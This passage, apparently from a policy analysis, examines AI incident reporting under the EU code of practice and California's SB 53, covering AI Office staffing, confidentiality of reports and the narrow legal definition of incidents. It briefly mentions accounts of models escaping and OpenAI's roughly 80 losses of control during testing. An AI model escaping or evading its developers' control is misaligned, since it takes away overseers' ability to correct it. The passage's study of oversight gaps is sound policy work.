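Virkkunen's remarks partly support the sceptics, because the Commission still learned of incidents from newspapers even with a reporting duty in place. But officials could spot the gap by comparing the companies' reports with the press, and could then demand an explanation. A false or incomplete report is more useful to a forum than silence if its staff can find the error or omission. When the code came out in July 2025, the experts who drafted its safety chapter backed a proposal to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. They also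 warned that the computing threshold might soon cover hundreds of models, though they had written the rules for about 5 to 15 companies. If the office has to read hundreds of reports with too few specialists, the sceptics will probably be right.

Confidentiality limits who can use the information companies report. The AI Office sees nearly everything in a Model Report, while the public gets at most a summary. In California, incident reports and assessments of internal use are exempt from public records requests. Some secrecy is necessary, since a detailed account of how a model escaped could help someone repeat it. Regulators could share the confidential parts with each other, and the European drafters wanted the AI Office to work closely with other governments. Otherwise, each regulator will keep a separate record of the same few companies' activities, using its own categories.

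The record also depends on which events count as incidents. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of the critical safety incidents it reviews. Few or none of OpenAI's 80 or so losses of control during testing may qualify. A summary with no incidents would be accurate under the legal definition but a poor guide to what happened in 2026. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to SB 53's definitions every year, but only to those that determine which models and developers the law covers. Legislators would have to amend the definition of an incident themselves to include near misses.
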